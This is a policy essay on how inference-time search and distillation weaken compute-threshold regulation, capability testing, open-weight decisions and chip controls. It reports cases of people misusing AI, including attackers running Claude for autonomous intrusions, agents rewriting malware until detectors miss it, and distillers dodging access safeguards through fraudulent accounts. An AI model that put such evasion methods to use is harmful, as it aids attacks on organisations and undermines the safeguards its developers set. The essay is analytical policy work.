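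Matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is also less of an achievement than it was when the EU chose that threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the threshold dates from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it in the months after April 2026. The Act's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A 10²⁴ FLOP model that uses search to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model may still be well short of the most advanced models.

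### Thresholds as a filter

Ruiloba Portilla argues that training-compute thresholds are still useful because the gains from longer reasoning level off before models trained with less compute catch up to those trained with more. He thinks this weakens Ord's example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performing like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although he also wants the people who set thresholds to allow for what inference can add. His data leave out repeated sampling with a verifier, the method most likely to produce such a jump.

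Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and they want a way to update them. A filter that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if it catches most of them and regulators have another way to reach the rest. EU law lets developers contest the presumption if they think the threshold wrongly caught their model, and it lets the Commission designate a model that the threshold missed.

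These two procedures are not equally effective. A developer above the line has a strong incentive to contest its classification, but one below it has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission or its panel has to discover a dangerous model itself. Search makes this harder because the model might first reach a dangerous level of performance when a user runs it. Work on designation also had low priority in 2026, according to an internal Commission note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and systemic-risk criteria as work to postpone.

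The filter argument doesn't apply to MIRI's 10²⁴ threshold, above which all training would be banned. MIRI's proposal would also start oversight at 10²², which leaves a margin below the ban. By Ord's rule, a model just under 10²² would need about 720 times its normal inference to match one at 10²⁴. Search could close that gap on some tasks, but an agreement with only the ban would have no margin.

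### Inference used to make training data

Ord's other route around the thresholds uses inference inside the laboratory. A developer has a model search for good answers, trains a new model to give those answers directly, and repeats this with the new model. The final model benefits from all that search without needing it at deployment, so its users don't pay for it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used search to improve its own network at the board game Go. The network suggested moves, and a tree search ran the network thousands of times before choosing one. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, then repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network had reached 3,055, about the level of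 a human professional.

It isn't clear that this works as well for language models. Forethought lists several ways it could fail, including an early plateau and a need for ever larger models. Go also has a perfect verifier, because a program can determine exactly who has won. Developers can come close to that in mathematics and programming, but a loop that trains on an unreliable verifier's judgements could teach the model to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

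Ruiloba Portilla considers this route harder to dismiss than search at deployment. He can't observe such loops directly, but he finds that the conditions for them are in place. Model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has fallen by about 42% a year, which makes generating data cheaper. He also estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year. That estimate is fragile, since a weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one group that contains an outlier. The other estimates of falling prices were mostly between 1.7-fold and 13-fold.

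The EU's rules count much of this compute. Suppose a developer has a model like DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters and a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it generates 100 trillion tokens of private solutions and trains the same model on the best 1%, generation adds 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold even without the new training. California's law includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its total but doesn't mention synthetic data, so it's less clear whether developers there must count the discarded solutions.

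A developer could reduce the compute total it counts under the EU rules by starting a new model in each round. If it continues training the same weights, it has to count all the compute that went into them. If it trains a new model on the old one's outputs, it counts the compute used to generate those outputs but not the compute used to train the old model, which is treated as a teacher. Five rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the same weights, but the total could stay at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a new model each round. The Commission might resist this reading, because its general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it treats a model's later development by the same company as part of one lifecycle.

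Ord was also worried that a company could run this process in secret, because the EU would require oversight only at deployment. The guidelines, which came out five months later, partly address this by requiring developers to notify the Commission before training is complete if they expect to exceed the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model can count as on the market when a company uses it internally for something essential to its products. A model used purely for research before release is still outside the Act's definition. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

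### Lower lines, capability triggers and duties on companies

The simplest remedy is to lower the training-compute threshold to account for what search could add. By Ord's rule, a model that uses m times its normal inference compute gains as much as it would from m^0.7 times its training compute. To cover every model that could match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by using 100 times its normal inference compute, lawmakers would need to set the threshold at 4 × 10²³ FLOP. For 10,000 times, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

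Thresholds that low could cover a smaller model while exempting a larger one. The examples in the European Commission's annex include a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion parameters that took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A threshold of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would impose the duties for systemic risk on the first but not the second. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold instead, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the number without reopening the Act, but as of April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so.

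Ord suggests two thresholds. The stricter duties would apply to any model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and to models above a smaller amount, such as 10²⁴, if the developer had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and exempted many ordinary models. Ord admits that it makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut. The rule could also become outdated quickly, since nearly every serious developer now trains models to reason at length, and the lower threshold would then be the only one that mattered.

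A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do something specified as dangerous, however little compute was used to train it. This is closest to what lawmakers care about, and the EU's designation power is already a version of it. But developers can't test a model before training it, though they can estimate its training compute. Test results also depend on how much inference compute the testers allow. A regulator would also have to choose which of thousands of small models to test. Training compute could still help with that choice, even if it no longer determined a model's legal status.

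Regulating companies instead of individual models avoids part of the problem. If a law applies to everything a large AI company does, the company can't escape it by keeping a model below the training-compute threshold and using inference-time search, or by using a powerful model only internally. SB 53 does this only in part, because a company's revenue matters only if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule based only on revenue or research spending would be harder to avoid, but it would miss a small company that distils a strong model for a few thousand dollars, and anyone who downloads the result and pays for the search.

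## Testing, open weights, chips and other controls

Once a law covers a model, much of the protection comes from the developer testing for dangerous capabilities before release and adding safeguards against those it finds. Goemans and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue that these tests miss a growing share of what a model can eventually do. They distinguish three sources of improvement after standard training. Inference gain comes from using more compute on each task. Systems gain comes from tools, narrow fine-tuning and the programs that guide a model through a long job. Asset gain comes from things the testers don't have, such as classified data.

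The bug searches by Paina and colleagues combined inference gain, from longer reasoning, with systems gain, from splitting each inspection into many small passes. Anyone can copy such a set-up once its design is public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attack software spreading this way. In November 2025, the company reported that a suspected state-sponsored group was using its Claude model to run largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free programs reproduced much of the set-up.

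Asset gain is the hardest to test for, because a developer can't measure the effect of data it doesn't have. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. Someone with such data and an open-weight model can fine-tune it privately, and a small model takes the least compute to fine-tune.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what search and tools can do, since the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but argue that more people can do dangerous things as widely available capabilities improve, even if the best results still need the best models. AISI's cyber tests partly support both sides, since cheap open-weight models kept up on some short tasks but not on the long network attack. Critics might also call the alternatives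 to model testing premature or unworkable. Goemans and colleagues concede many of the practical problems, but argue for preparing alternatives before testing has clearly failed.

### Choosing a budget for a test

AISI's cyber tests showed how much a score depends on the compute the tester allows. For a result to be useful, the tester therefore has to report the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, the tools available and the method for choosing among the answers.

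Testers cannot afford to measure the most that a model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also requires developers to account for inference compute. AISI allowed 50 to 100 million tokens per attempt in its largest cyber tests.

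Suppose the actor is a criminal with $10,000. At AISI's prices, that pays for about 118 attempts of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester who gives each model ten attempts covers about a twelfth of the attempts the criminal could afford with Opus, but less than an eight-hundredth of those with DeepSeek. The cheaper model therefore needs many more test attempts than the stronger one.

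The scoring should also match what the attacker can check. Attackers can run an exploit to see whether it works, so a cyber test should count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They can't easily check instructions for a biological weapon, so a test of those should score the answer an attacker would choose.

### Extrapolating to an attacker with more money

Testers can seldom try everything a determined attacker might, so a model that fails every test may still succeed for an attacker. If a model fails 100 out of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 8,400 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

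The number of failures a tester needs to see follows from the formula for repeated attempts. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that an attacker who makes K attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The number of consecutive failures required is

n = K × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28K

The tester must therefore spend about 28 times as much as the attacker on every task, or roughly $280,000 for the attacker with $10,000.

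Testing each stage of a task separately can take far fewer attempts than testing the whole task. If a task has four stages and the model passes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who starts the model at each stage in turn can estimate all four rates from about 400 shorter attempts and multiply them. An attacker making 8,400 full attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success, and a better chance if they could check and repeat individual stages. Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one stage doesn't affect the next, which may be wrong for an attack where an early mistake alerts the defenders.

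Testers can also fit a curve to results at several budgets and extend it to larger ones. In AISI's example, a model reaches 30% with 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 percentage points with each doubling. If that continued, it would reach 48% with 500 million. But models can level off, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the network attack. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising for inference gains because researchers have found scaling laws for them, though they say developers can't yet rely on these forecasts for safety decisions. Gains from new tools and agent programs are harder to predict, so an extrapolation mostly applies to existing search methods.

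### Releasing model weights

When a new search method makes a closed model more dangerous, the model's developer can limit token budgets, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. For example, the weights of the small Qwen model that recursive self-aggregation improved were already available when researchers published the method. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new methods and to retest models already in use. Developers who retest an open-weight model can warn defenders about a new capability but can't remove it from downloaded copies.

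A developer planning an open release should therefore leave some safety margin for improvements in inference-time search. One rough way to do this is to test a larger model from the same family, perhaps one trained with ten times the compute, and judge whether its capabilities would be acceptable in the model being released.

Restricting open weights also has major drawbacks. Most of the outside research on search uses open-weight models, because researchers can fine-tune them, measure their compute and repeat one another's experiments. Open weights also let users keep confidential data on their own machines, and competition between hosts keeps prices down. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that limits on the spread of AI impede beneficial uses as well as harmful ones and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

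Enforcement could also become very intrusive. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She thinks enforcing permanent limits on AI capabilities would become similarly intrusive as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear controls, which can rely on the need for enriched uranium, have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

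The risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. If a new small model with search only matches an existing open-weight model with search, withholding it would deprive users of a cheaper tool and barely slow an attacker. The case for delay is much stronger for the first open-weight model that can do something dangerous, particularly if one success is enough to cause widespread harm and the attacker can automatically check whether an attempt worked.

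Protecting closed weights from theft keeps a capability scarce only if no open-weight model can reach it through search. Small models are also easier to steal because their files are smaller. If a thief could copy only 1 GB a day without being noticed, a 4-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take about four days, and a 671-billion-parameter model at the same precision would take nearly two years.

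Heavy search also gives criminals a reason to steal access to inference. Anthropic describes an attacker who took an AI access key from one victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Somebody else paid for the compute, so the attacker's budget no longer limited the search.

### Distillation without permission

Distillation produced many of the best small models, and a company can do it without the teacher's weights by collecting the teacher's answers through a paid service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this without permission. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. OpenAI had made similar allegations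 that month in a memo to Congress, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

Anthropic's September report attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
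| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The company also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the companies' campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

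China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). After an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. SenseTime was among the laboratories Anthropic named in September. Other critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its models on other people's writing, according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*.

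The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps some capabilities much more than others. A laboratory that lacks a training process for some skill can gain a lot quickly, while most distillation is routine processing of existing data. Anthropic has detailed account records but also a commercial interest in the dispute. Its counts are good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but not that it accounts for most of Chinese models' performance.

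Anthropic's defences include detecting suspicious patterns of use, closing accounts and hiding Claude's full reasoning. Its *Preserved thinking* describes another, which rejects a request if the user has changed the conversation preceding a hidden piece of reasoning. By December 2026, this restriction applied to every account on Anthropic's two newest models and to recently opened accounts on four others. Some legitimate developers had to rewrite software that shortens or edits long conversations.

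According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that its safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. But distillation doesn't need much data. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples for its distilled models, and by Anthropic's count, Zhipu processed nearly that many exchanges in ten days. If Zhipu's rate fell by 90%, collecting 800,000 would take about three and a half months, and if it fell by 99%, nearly three years. Alibaba peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, and even at 1% of that rate it would need only about four weeks. Access limits can therefore delay a small operation by years, but may barely delay the largest ones.

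Stronger safeguards on one model can also send distillers to another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from its well-protected Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model. Access limits don't protect an open-weight teacher. If a company distils a closed model into an open-weight model, everyone else can distil the open-weight model without contacting the closed model's developer.

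Anthropic warns that a student model trained by distillation doesn't inherit its teacher model's safeguards. It also says its own research found that distillation can give the student dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. But stricter limits affect legitimate customers too. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

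### Chips and data centres

Chips training a large model together must exchange updates constantly, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Search doesn't need this, because separate attempts at a problem can run on machines in different countries and only the answers have to be collected in one place. An older chip can produce the same answer more slowly, provided it has enough memory for the model. Ord expects this to make chip export controls, data-centre monitoring and customer checks less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

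One home computer may be enough for a modest search. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and fits on a consumer graphics card. By Ord's rule, the model needs about 27 times its normal inference compute to perform like one with ten times the training compute. If a normal answer has 1,000 tokens, the search generates 27,000, which takes nine minutes at 50 tokens a second. No plausible restriction on advanced chips would prevent a search of this size.

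The largest searches, however, could require many chips. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might need about 3 × 10²² FLOP per programming question to match one trained with 10²⁷, according to an uncertain estimate from Villalobos and Atkinson's data. At the speed the European Commission assumes in its examples, one H100 would take nearly two years to do this for each question, and 700 would take a day. Answering a thousand questions in 100 days would require 7,000 chips, while training the larger model in that time would require about 230,000.

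Export controls can therefore limit how many people a country's companies can serve, how many very large searches they can run and whether they can train frontier models. They can't do much to stop one group from running a small model on a few questions. Toner similarly calls the controls useless for stopping someone with eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on what the controls are meant to achieve, which makes it hard to judge whether they work.

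Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because collecting answers and training on them at scale takes advanced chips. But distillation can require little compute. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 2,200 hours on one H100. Even if Alibaba had trained a model with 37 billion active parameters once on all 151 million exchanges, at 8,800 tokens each, the training could have taken about a week on 1,000 H100s. Chip controls may do more to limit the pretraining that comes before distillation and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

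### Checks by cloud companies

Somebody without enough chips for a large search has to rent them, which gives the cloud company a chance to intervene. Goemans and colleagues consider three checks the company could make: verifying who its customers are, scanning some activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual amounts of inference. One objection to customer verification is that it conflicts with privacy rules. Scanning is easier when the cloud company runs the model than when a customer rents bare hardware, where it would require advances in secure computing.

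Unusually heavy inference use is a warning sign only if dangerous searches are much larger than ordinary work. Running 71 of the long cyber runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $85, too little to stand out on a business account. A search costing $32,000 might stand out on a student's account, but not on a software company's. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining the checks. A sign of dangerous content together with a sudden rise in compute could justify a closer look, unless the activity fits the known work of a verified customer.

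Determined users can also avoid detection by using other accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones. A search split into independent attempts is easier to hide this way, because each account needs to run only a few of them.

### Rules for systems, companies and agents

The maker of an agent program that greatly improves a model may understand the combined system better than the model's developer does. Goemans and colleagues suggest that makers of such systems run their own safety tests, especially in coding and cybersecurity. They would exempt most ordinary products, such as language-learning apps, because these rarely make the model more dangerous. It is hard to identify the few products that do, and a free program may have no company behind it to run the tests.

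Company rules could require an extra review before a service offers much longer reasoning or a new agent system, so they would cover a developer that raises the inference budget without changing the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that company rules work poorly for open-weight models, can turn into box-ticking, and may protect established firms if they take the form of licences. The last concession is more notable because most of them work for one of those firms.

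The proposals for agents include identity numbers, limits on what an agent may access and tests of how groups of agents behave together. Someone running a small model at home could ignore all of these, but a bank or software repository could still refuse access to agents without a recognised identity, however little their models cost to run.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She would lengthen the buffer through limited delays to open releases and better forecasts of specific dangers.

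Inference-time search affects both when the buffer starts and when it ends. Suppose a developer discovers that its best model can carry out a dangerous attack for $1 million per success, and the likely attackers can afford $10,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, defenders have two years, and if it falls fivefold, almost three. A new search method that makes the attack ten times cheaper shortens that time by 12 to 17 months. Toner says one way her strategy could fail is if models that have already spread suddenly improve.

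Testing with a large budget gives defenders more of this time. A developer that never spends more than $10,000 on a test task would discover the capability in this example no earlier than the attackers. Ord similarly suggests that if the first AI systems to match people at some job depend on heavy inference, they may at first cost more than human workers. Policymakers and safety researchers would then have a chance to see these systems before they are widely used.

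Defenders can use the same search methods as attackers. GPT-5.6 Luna's repeated bug searches overlap, which helps defenders because an attacker using the same model and method will mostly miss the bugs that the defender missed. An attacker with a different model may find others, so a defender who can afford ten searches should probably split them among several models instead of running one model ten times.

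Attackers can use some defences as verifiers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and kept rewriting it until the products no longer detected it. The agents used the detection results to decide when to stop, much as a coding model uses a test suite. More inference makes this loop more effective, so defenders can't rely only on recognising known malicious code. Fixing the underlying flaw removes the attacker's target, but only after users install the fix.

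Toner therefore suggests measures beyond better AI tools, such as helping the operators of power grids and other vital services improve their security, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as examples rather than expert recommendations, and warns that they may not be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years. Goemans and colleagues note that the US government's AI plan already requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Such screening can stop a dangerous order whether the instructions came from a frontier model or from a small model that made thousands of attempts.
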